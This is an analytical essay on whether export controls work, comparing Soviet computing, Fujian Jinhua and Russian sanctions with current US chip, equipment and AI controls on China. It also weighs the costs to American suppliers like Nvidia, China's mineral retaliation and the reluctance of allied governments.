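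Ryad gave the Soviet Union better computers than it had designed itself, but copying tied it to IBM's older products. The table shows how far behind the Soviet Union was at different times. The figures for the 1970s and 1984 come from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), which compares the dates when each side first delivered equivalent products.

| Technology | Soviet lag |
|---|---|
| First stored-program computer, 1951 | 2 years (behind Britain) |
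| Ryad mainframes, 1970s | 7 to 8 years |
| Memory chips, 1984 | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors and minicomputers, 1984 | 4 to 6 years |
| Supercomputers, 1984 | At least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks, 1984 | About 10 years |

Comparing the dates of first deliveries understates the Soviet lag, because the Soviet Union made so few of each product. The CIA added about four years to the lag in mainframes once it allowed for quantity, quality and price. It suspected that Soviet factories made between a hundredth and a thousandth as many microprocessors as the non-communist world, which shipped over 60 million in 1983. That would put Soviet output at roughly 60,000 to 600,000.

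American agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was catching up. The Defense Department calculated that theft and smuggling had cut the Soviet lag in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind for the rest of the 1980s. Both could be right, because a country can narrow the gap through theft for ten years and then fail to keep up. But the department was arguing for tighter controls at the time, and large estimates of stolen technology helped its case.

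### Embargo or central planning?

The CIA's 1985 assessment lists nine reasons for the Soviet lag, and the Western embargo isn't one of them. Most concern the planned economy. Factories had to meet quotas for numbers of machines, so they neglected quality and repairs. Managers gained little from trying anything new, and secrecy led separate institutes to duplicate each other's work.

Soviet factories could fall far short of their planned output even when no embargo kept out foreign technology. A Japanese company built a factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, to make a type of computer memory and handed it over in December 1976, with documentation detailed enough to build copies. The company itself stopped making this kind of memory the same year. The factory could produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity.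 The CIA blamed poor Soviet metal, not the Japanese machinery.

Soviet organisations also wasted the computers they got. Goodman cites a research institute in Uzbekistan that ran its Ryad machine for three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen, in a room without air conditioning. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe a truck factory, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all seeking the same IBM computer.

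The embargo did matter for production equipment. An earlier CIA document reported that the controls had so far kept the Soviet Union from getting the technology to mass-produce integrated circuits. The agency thought that even with Western equipment, the country might produce only a copy of a computer by 1975 that American factories had learned to make in 1964. Soviet agents later obtained a lot of chipmaking equipment illegally, and American and West German companies helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory.

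Nobody has managed to separate the embargo's effect on Soviet technology from that of central planning. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a leading study by the economist Philip Hanson, who thought the embargo "probably" did a good deal to delay Soviet military technology, but the paper itself concludes that central planning mattered more. Galeev and Sastry think CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", then call its results mixed. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from AFSA, the American diplomats' association, finds little hard evidence either way. The two causes probably made each other worse, since an economy that is bad at improvising suffers more when it can't buy a part.

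Because central planning did so much damage, the Soviet case can't show that similar controls would hold China back as far. It is better evidence against the idea that scarcity reliably breeds innovation. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists, a government willing to spend heavily, and more than 40 years to respond before it broke up in 1991, but it never built a competitive computer industry.

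### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, founded in 2016 with Chinese state money, planned to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. It built a factory costing more than $5 billion and relied on the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC to develop its manufacturing process. Micron, the American memory maker, accused both companies of stealing its designs.

In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, arguing that its output could threaten the American memory makers that supply the US armed forces. American equipment companies soon withdrew the engineers who were installing and tuning their machines, and UMC suspended its part of the project. Jinhua's factory was nearly finished, but the company couldn't begin mass production as planned.

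UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Micron settled with Jinhua in 2023, and an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024, but the acquittal didn't take it off the Entity List. By then Jinhua had lost more than five years in a business where each generation of chips soon becomes cheap and outdated.

Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing shrinks Chinese firms but doesn't usually force them out of business. Jinhua was unusually vulnerable because it had no product to sell while it looked for substitutes, and it depended on outsiders for both its machines and its know-how. Huawei, by contrast, had customers, savings and thousands of experienced engineers when it lost its suppliers.

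The listing stopped one company but did not stop China from making DRAM. CXMT, another Chinese DRAM maker founded in 2016, was not on the Entity List at the time, kept buying American machines and began production in 2019. It is now China's main memory maker. CXMT may have done better partly because it had a stronger technical base, including designs from a bankrupt German company. But both companies had state money, and the contrast between them suggests that access to equipment and the people who service it mattered more.

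### Russia after 2014 and after 2022

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, American and European sanctions targeted particular Russian companies, many of them state-owned or close to the government. Nigmatulina (2023), in *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*, compared them with other firms in the same industries, using data on about 600,000 firms. The sanctioned firms had 38% more capital relative to the others after the sanctions, because the government gave them contracts, loans and subsidies. An earlier version, Nigmatulina (2022), put the gain at 35% for capital and 21% for revenue.

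This support made Russia as a whole less productive. Nigmatulina judged how well each firm used its capital by estimating what an extra rouble of it would earn:

Extra revenue per rouble = α × R / K

The return on an extra rouble of capital is the firm's revenue divided by its capital, multiplied by capital's contribution to production in that industry. Suppose that contribution is 0.3 and two firms each have capital of 100 million roubles. If a sanctioned firm has revenue of 40 million and an unsanctioned one has 120 million, an extra rouble earns 12 kopecks at the first and 36 at the second, so moving a rouble to the sanctioned firm costs the economy 24 kopecks. Nigmatulina found that the sanctioned firms already had too much capital before 2014, and estimates that giving them more lowered Russia's overall productivity by 0.33%, or up to 1% by another calculation.

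The 38% gain is relative to other firms, so some of it may reflect those firms' losses. Keerati's *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions* finds that sanctioned companies shrank less than their peers, which is a much weaker success. Other studies found that sanctioned firms did worse than their peers. Nigmatulina thinks one of these studies got that result because it included foreign companies owned by sanctioned Russians.

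The export bans that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did more damage. They covered goods that had made up 36% of Russia's imports by value. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compared banned and permitted imports using difference-in-differences, and found that shipments of banned goods from the countries that banned them fell by 55%. Imports of these goods from friendlier countries such as China and Turkey rose by nearly 150%, but almost all of the increase was goods made elsewhere and rerouted. About two-thirds of the increase came from the sanctioning countries.

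Rerouting made up for only about half of the loss, so Russia's total imports of the banned products fell by 27%. Firms that had relied on these imports lost 14% of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. Their competitors didn't make up for the lost sales. The state didn't rescue the firms either, and the value of their government contracts fell by 31%. The data end in December 2023, which is too soon to see whether Russian substitutes will appear.

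The sanctions on Russia after 2014 mainly cut companies off from foreign loans, which the government could replace with its own money. Foreign machines and components were harder to replace. This probably helps explain why Chinese subsidies can keep a listed company in business without getting it an EUV machine.

Even effective bans may not stop a military programme that needs only small quantities of the banned goods. Euromaidan Press' *Export controls need Cold War-style overhaul to stop weapons tech flow* (2025) summarises an analysis by Olena Tregub and Marc DeVore, who found that Russia still gets critical Western electronics for its weapons. They think the Cold War controls worked better. But even under those controls, the CIA believed in 1985 that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects and that civilian users bore most of the shortage.

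### What separated the cases

The table compares these four cases with the five in which an embargo supposedly backfired. "Skill" and "home market" refer to whoever had to replace the missing supply, such as French cotton spinners or European satellite makers, even when the embargo targeted someone else. The ratings are rough judgements, and a specialist in any one case might change some of them.

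| Case | Result | Other suppliers | Unity of sanctioning side | Complexity | Existing skill | Home market | State funds | Technical change | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cotton, 1806 | Industry grew | Smugglers | Weak | Low | Some | Large | Some | Medium | 7 years |
| Soviet pipe, 1962 | Short delay | Few | Weak | Low | Some | Large | Ample | Slow | 4 years |
| Satellites, 1999 | European makers gained | Several | US alone | High | High | Small | Some | Medium | 15 years |
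| Supercomputer chips, 2015 | Delay, then substitutes | Few | US alone | High | High | Small | Ample | Fast | 11 years so far |
| Rare earths, 2010 | Users adapted | Very few | China alone | Medium | High | Large | Some | Slow | 5 years |
| Soviet computing, 1949 | Stayed behind | Few | Fairly strong | High | Some | Medium | Ample | Fast | 42 years |
| Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | Production stalled | Few | Strong in practice | High | Low | Large | Ample | Fast | 8 years so far |
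| Russian firms, 2014 | State protected them | The state | Strong | Low (loans) | Not relevant | Medium | Ample | Not relevant | 6 years studied |
| Russian imports, 2022 | Output fell | Middlemen | Fairly strong | Mixed | Some | Medium | Limited | Mixed | 4 years so far |

A product's complexity matters mainly in relation to the skill of the people trying to replace it. Satellites and supercomputer chips are extremely complex, but the people who had to replace the American versions already knew how to make good ones. Neither state funding nor a large home market separates the successes from the failures. The Soviet Union and Fujian Jinhua had plenty of money and still got stuck. Jinhua also had a large home market, while Europe's satellite makers succeeded without one.

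Unity among allies matters less when one country controls the supply. The United States could block Intel's processors on its own, but it needed its allies to keep wide steel pipe from the Soviet Union, and several of them wanted to sell it. Unity also tends to weaken over time. CoCom worked fairly well in the 1960s with a narrow list of restricted goods, but by the 1970s its members were granting thousands of exceptions a year. Even the countries that sanctioned Russia in 2022 banned noticeably different sets of products (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025, *Trade Sanctions against Russia*).

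Rapid technical change makes copying less useful. If a product's performance doubles every d years, a copy that arrives L years late is behind by a factor of:

Gap = 2^(L/d)

If computers double in performance every two years, a machine that arrives eight years late is one-sixteenth as fast as the newest one. The same delay matters less for steel pipe, because an eight-year-old design is still good. But rapid change also makes it harder to decide what to control. The National Academies' *High-Performance Computing* points out that leading-edge computing technology becomes ordinary within a few years, so a fixed threshold soon covers goods that anyone can buy.

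### Applying the comparison to China

The embargo on chipmaking equipment meets most of the conditions that made past embargoes work. Only one company makes EUV machines, they are among the most complex products in the world, and China has little experience of building them. China's position resembles that of the Soviet Union without mass-production equipment, or of Jinhua after the engineers left. The embargo's weak point is coordination between the exporting countries. CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, but the United States announced its rules before its partners did, and Chinese factories used the delay to stockpile older lithography machines. China can also hire people the Soviet Union couldn't. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes a Huawei research centre for chipmaking equipment with about 30,000 employees, including many from ASML and its American counterparts.

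**AI chips** are a mixed case. Chinese companies can already design them, and similar existing skills helped China replace Intel's supercomputer chips and European companies win satellite orders. Chinese designers also have a very large home market and generous state support. But they depend on factories that face the equipment controls, and the chips improve so quickly that a late copy is worth much less. Washington's exceptions, such as its approval of H200 sales, also resemble those under CoCom in the 1970s. Chip controls alone would therefore resemble the embargoes that backfired, but combined with equipment controls they look more like those that held their targets back.

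**Rented compute** most resembles Russia's rerouted imports, because it gives Chinese firms access to American goods through third countries. Chinese skill and state money don't help much, since almost all the chips worth renting come from companies under US jurisdiction. The November 2026 rule could work better than the Russian bans did, because rented chips stay outside the target country. The weak point is again unity, because Malaysia and its neighbours have no quarrel with China comparable to Washington's, and they earn money from the data centres.

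AI models meet few of the conditions for a successful embargo. China has many good developers of its own, researchers publish most of the basic methods, and anyone with an account can learn from a foreign model's answers. IBM's software was similarly hard to keep from the Soviet bloc, because so many people already had it. Bans on models therefore look most like the satellite rules, which pushed customers towards competitors that were nearly as good. The main factor in favour of bans is that AI changes quickly, so a Chinese user who has to wait for a substitute misses more than a buyer of steel pipe would.

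The biggest difference between China and the Soviet Union is in how well they absorb foreign technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Chinese companies are far better at this, as their success in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail shows, and that the chip controls may therefore be strengthening China. The first claim is convincing, but the second doesn't follow from it. Chinese companies learned much of what they know about these products from foreign partners. The controls are meant to cut off that kind of help, and losing it may hurt a country more if it is very good at absorbing technology.

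The same history gives a better reason to doubt that the controls will last. The Soviet bloc never accounted for more than about 10% of CoCom members' trade, yet the members still quarrelled about it. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can withhold important exports of its own.

### The limits of historical comparison

Nine cases are too few to show which of eight conditions matters most, because even if each condition were either present or absent, they could combine in 256 ways. The four cases with the most united suppliers also differ from the rest in many other respects, so effects of Russia's weak economy or Jinhua's inexperience could easily be mistaken for effects of supplier unity.

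Some of the ratings also depend on hindsight. Huawei's engineers look highly skilled partly because the company survived, and Jinhua's look unskilled partly because they didn't get the chance to finish their work. A fair test would use expert ratings of both companies made before the United States listed them.

People remember surprising failures better than expected successes. Suppose that 10 out of 100 embargoes backfire, and that historians write about 8 of those 10 but only 18 of the other 90. Someone who read all 26 accounts would think that 31% of embargoes backfire, about three times the true rate. Historians rarely write about a company that never got its machines and closed. Sales that caused scandals also left more records than sales that CoCom prevented. The best-known Cold War case is the sale of Japanese and Norwegian machine tools that made Soviet submarines quieter.

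Large databases of sanctions don't solve this problem, because they mostly record whether the target government changed its policy. Egorov and colleagues distinguish the aim of changing policy from that of damaging a country's ability to produce things. An embargo that delayed Chinese chipmaking by ten years while Beijing conceded nothing would count as a political failure. The American ban on ZTE in 2018 would count as a success, since the company paid a $1 billion penalty and replaced its board within months. But the ban also helped persuade YMTC to start removing American equipment from its factories.

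## What do the controls cost the countries that impose them?

The controls have cost some American companies a lot of business, but there is little sign that they have slowed American AI. Nvidia has more than replaced its lost Chinese sales with sales elsewhere. American makers of chipmaking equipment missed a boom in Chinese orders that went to European and Japanese rivals. Retaliation may be the most serious consequence, because China's limits on mineral exports have already led Washington to drop or suspend some of its own rules.

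These costs matter because controls that set Chinese developers back by two or three months would still shrink the American lead if they set American developers back by more. That seems unlikely in the short run, since American developers buy chips rather than sell them. AI chips are scarce, so OpenAI can buy a chip that Nvidia can't sell to Alibaba. Any harm would come more slowly, if chip designers and toolmakers earned less, did less research and eventually offered American developers worse chips than they would otherwise have had.

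### American companies that lost Chinese customers

The main evidence on American suppliers comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, studied companies whose Chinese customers the US government had added to the Entity List or to two similar lists. They used a database of business relationships to find the suppliers, then checked how investors reacted to each announcement:

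Abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Across 250 events from 2010 to 2022, the suppliers' shares did about 2.5% worse over the 20 days after each event than they normally would have, given how the rest of the market moved. That is a loss of $857 million for the average supplier, or roughly $130 billion for all 156.

The total is a rough estimate. Crosignani and colleagues seem to have applied the average percentage fall in share price to a company of average value, which overstates the loss if the largest companies' shares fell by less. But they counted each supplier only once, although some were affected by several announcements, which understates the loss. Their margin of error for the average fall in the first few days after an announcement runs from 1.5% to 3.8%, which would put the total between about $80 billion and $200 billion.

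Most of this loss is unrelated to AI chips. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* treats the 2.5% fall as a reaction to the chip rules of October 2022, but the study that produced the figure measured reactions to the listing of particular companies over 12 years. The CSIS article also gives a better measure of the reaction to the chip rules, an index of the 30 largest American semiconductor companies, which fell 8% after the October 2022 announcement and 3% after the October 2023 update, and later recovered.

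The suppliers' businesses suffered too. Crosignani and colleagues compared them with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to listed customers. Relative to those companies, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, their employment by 7.1%, and their operating profit by a quarter of its usual level. Banks also gave the suppliers fewer term loans, with higher interest rates and shorter repayment periods.

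For their estimates of revenue, profit and jobs, Crosignani and colleagues left out the 16 of 145 cases in which the first listing of a customer wasn't the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This tilts the sample towards companies that investors expected to suffer. They report that including those cases made the results noisier but didn't change them much.

Many suppliers cut off more Chinese customers than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that weren't on any list, probably because they feared these customers would pass goods to listed ones. In the three years after a listing, they didn't find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss.

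The listed Chinese companies coped better. They ended up with about as many suppliers as before, because they replaced American ones with Chinese ones. Their existing suppliers from other countries also earned more revenue, especially those based in countries allied with the United States.

### Who made the sales instead

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, looks at trade in products instead of listed companies. It tracks monthly exports of 32 kinds of chips, machines and related goods from January 2017 to August 2024. To isolate the effect of the American rules, it compares sales of controlled products to China with sales of the same products to other countries, and with sales of uncontrolled chip products to China.

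American chip exports to China fell by 22% or 36%, depending on the method. The smaller estimate is only weakly statistically significant. American exports of chipmaking equipment didn't change measurably, but other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan.

The 66% is probably too high an estimate of the controls' effect. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for each broad type of product, the estimate fell to about 37%. Some of these sales also came early because Chinese buyers were stockpiling, which may have reduced later sales. Customs categories are also broad, and many of the machines were probably for older chips that no government restricted.

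American toolmakers mostly missed out on growth. *Collateral Damage* cites figures showing that their exports to China fell only from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023, possibly because Chinese factories bought more of the machines that were still legal to export. But their rivals were selling far more, and a factory that has learned to use a Japanese machine may well buy the next one from the same company.

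The American trade figures also leave out much of Nvidia's loss, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Taiwan was the only other exporter in the study whose chip sales and equipment sales to China both fell.

Marco Macchiavelli, who worked on the New York Fed study, argues in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* that the controls are "a self-inflicted wound" if Washington wants leverage over China. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS reply that a company's position relative to its competitors matters more than its lost sales. They think the greater danger is that foreign suppliers will step in, help China reach the frontier sooner and leave American companies facing Chinese rivals around the world.

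The test is right, but the equipment controls of 2022 to 2024 did badly on it. China got many of the machines it wanted, and American toolmakers lost business to the companies that sold them. This is a stronger argument for coordinating the controls with allies than for dropping them.

### Nvidia's lost sales

Nvidia's largest single loss from the controls came in April 2025, when BIS began requiring a licence for the H20. The company wrote off $4.5 billion of chips and orders, couldn't ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next (Nvidia, 2025). Together, the lost sales came to $10.5 billion, about a tenth of what the company would otherwise have sold in those two quarters.

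The write-off was so large partly because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had few other buyers for the chips. A steady policy, whether strict or lenient, would have avoided this particular loss.

Since then, demand elsewhere has been far larger than demand from China. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up $19.6 billion from the previous quarter. That increase is more than twice the $8 billion it had once expected to lose in a quarter. Licensed sales to China made up only 2% of the total. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company has left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast.

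Beijing's own limits explain some of the missing sales, since BIS had cleared H200 sales to more than ten Chinese companies by May 2026 (MLex, *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay*, 2026). Published sales figures are also a poor guide to what Chinese customers buy. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's sales to customers with a Chinese billing address fell from $3.7 billion to $2.8 billion in a year, but a billing address doesn't show where the chips went.

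Nvidia can easily replace its Chinese sales only while chips are scarce. Suppose it can make 6 million chips a year and buyers outside China want 7 million. Losing the Chinese market then costs it almost nothing. But if a downturn cuts that demand to 4 million, Nvidia loses the 1 million chips it could have sold in China. Such a downturn is possible because a few very large cloud companies provide more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. By then, Chinese customers might also have grown used to Huawei's chips.

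### Do lost sales reduce research?

The usual argument is that chip companies pay for research out of sales, so a company that loses its sales to China will fall behind. *Collateral Damage* calls the worst case a "death spiral", in which lower revenue leads to less research, worse products and still lower revenue. China bought 31.4% of the world's chips in 2022, and American companies supplied 53.4% of what China bought. American sales to China therefore made up about 17% of the world market, and losing all of them would seriously hurt American chip companies.

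Nvidia shows no sign of a death spiral. The table combines its research spending with the revenue figures in Nvidia's *Revenue by Market Platform*.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Research spending | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $26.0 billion | $2.7 billion | 10.4% |
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.0 billion | 9.1% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | $4.3 billion | 9.2% |
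| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $7.1 billion | 7.3% |

Even in the quarter of the H20 write-off, Nvidia spent 47% more on research than a year earlier. Research spending has fallen as a share of revenue since 2024 because revenue has grown so quickly. Lack of money isn't limiting its research, since it returned about $26 billion to shareholders in the quarter to July 2026, more than three and a half times what it spent on research (Nvidia, 2026). It might still have started more projects if it had expected to sell the results in China, but there is no way to tell from its accounts.

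The argument is more plausible for smaller companies and toolmakers. A supplier that has $10 billion in revenue and always spends 15% of it on research would cut its research budget by $129 million a year if revenue fell 8.6%. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warned around early 2024 that some American equipment companies had lost significant revenue and might fall behind in research as a result. Bonnet and colleagues also cite a study that found less innovation at American suppliers of restricted products.

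*Collateral Damage*, the New York Fed study, found no clear fall in suppliers' capital spending, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show whether they cut research. Capital spending mostly covers buildings and machines, while companies usually record researchers' pay as a running cost. The 7.1% fall in employment could include researchers.

Some early warnings were too gloomy. *Collateral Damage* suggested that the phone-chip designer Qualcomm might lose over $10 billion of revenue in 2024 because Huawei had switched to its own processors, but Qualcomm's total revenue rose that year. The costs may be spreading to more companies, however. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

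### Chinese retaliation

China's first responses hurt individual companies. In May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. That August, Intel gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of Tower, an Israeli chipmaker, because Chinese regulators hadn't ruled on it in time. Micron's revenue fell 49% in its 2023 financial year. *Collateral Damage* suggests that the ban contributed to the fall, but it can't have contributed much, because memory prices had already collapsed around the world and the financial year ended only about three months after the ban.

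Minerals gave Beijing much more power to retaliate. In July 2023 it announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in October it did the same for graphite, which is used in batteries. China produced 90% of the world's gallium and 60% of its germanium. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted at the time that the initial effect was small because Beijing was approving licences. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

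In April 2025 China began requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. A missing $50 magnet can hold up production of a $40,000 car, and Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week that May. China was responding mainly to President Trump's tariffs, so the chip controls are not responsible for the whole cost.

Even so, the rare-earth limits changed American export policy. Girishankar and Borman say the Trump administration reversed some chip restrictions after China eased its limits, and they worry that this makes the controls look negotiable. In autumn 2025 the two countries made a similar trade. In September BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have made it harder to evade the list by restructuring. Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth rules, including for some goods made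 abroad with Chinese materials. At the end of October the two governments agreed to suspend both sets of rules for a year, and China also suspended its ban on selling the three metals to the United States.

If China can make Washington withdraw a control by withholding minerals, Washington has to weigh the risk of a shortage before imposing any new one. That risk doesn't appear in any company's accounts. The threat may weaken if China keeps using it, because manufacturers learn to do without Chinese minerals, as some started to do after China cut exports in 2010. But new mines and refineries take years to build.

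On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology that is already public. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

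The draft should have little effect on American companies for now, because they can keep using existing Chinese open-weight models. If Beijing used licences to hold back new models, the effect would be larger, and Chinese developers would lose foreign users. That is presumably why the draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

### Allies and their companies

Allied companies gain when the United States acts alone and lose when their own governments join in. Suppose an American and a Dutch toolmaker each sell China $1 billion of similar machines a year. If only Washington bans the sales, the Dutch company can sell $2 billion a year and China loses nothing. If the Dutch government then joins the ban, its company loses that $2 billion, twice what the American company lost.

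This helps explain why allies have adopted narrower rules. When CSIS published *Balancing the Ledger*, Japan had no equivalent of the Entity List, and neither Japanese nor Dutch rules named China as a country of concern. Allied governments did not regulate goods made abroad, as the United States does, so their companies could keep trading through foreign subsidiaries. *Collateral Damage* adds that Germany and South Korea had not adopted similar chip controls by then.

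American companies have long complained that such gaps let foreign rivals take their customers for good. In a commentary on the H200, CEPA claims that tighter controls on machine tools in the 1980s drove American makers out of business and left the United States dependent on foreign suppliers. The timing doesn't fit that claim well, because Washington tightened those controls after the scandal over Japanese and Norwegian sales to the Soviet Union became public in 1987, when American makers had already lost much of their market to Japanese competitors.

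Washington can use the foreign direct product rule to override some allied reluctance, but allied companies then bear costs that their own governments didn't choose. The November 2026 rule on remote access similarly imposes costs on data-centre owners in Malaysia and its neighbours.
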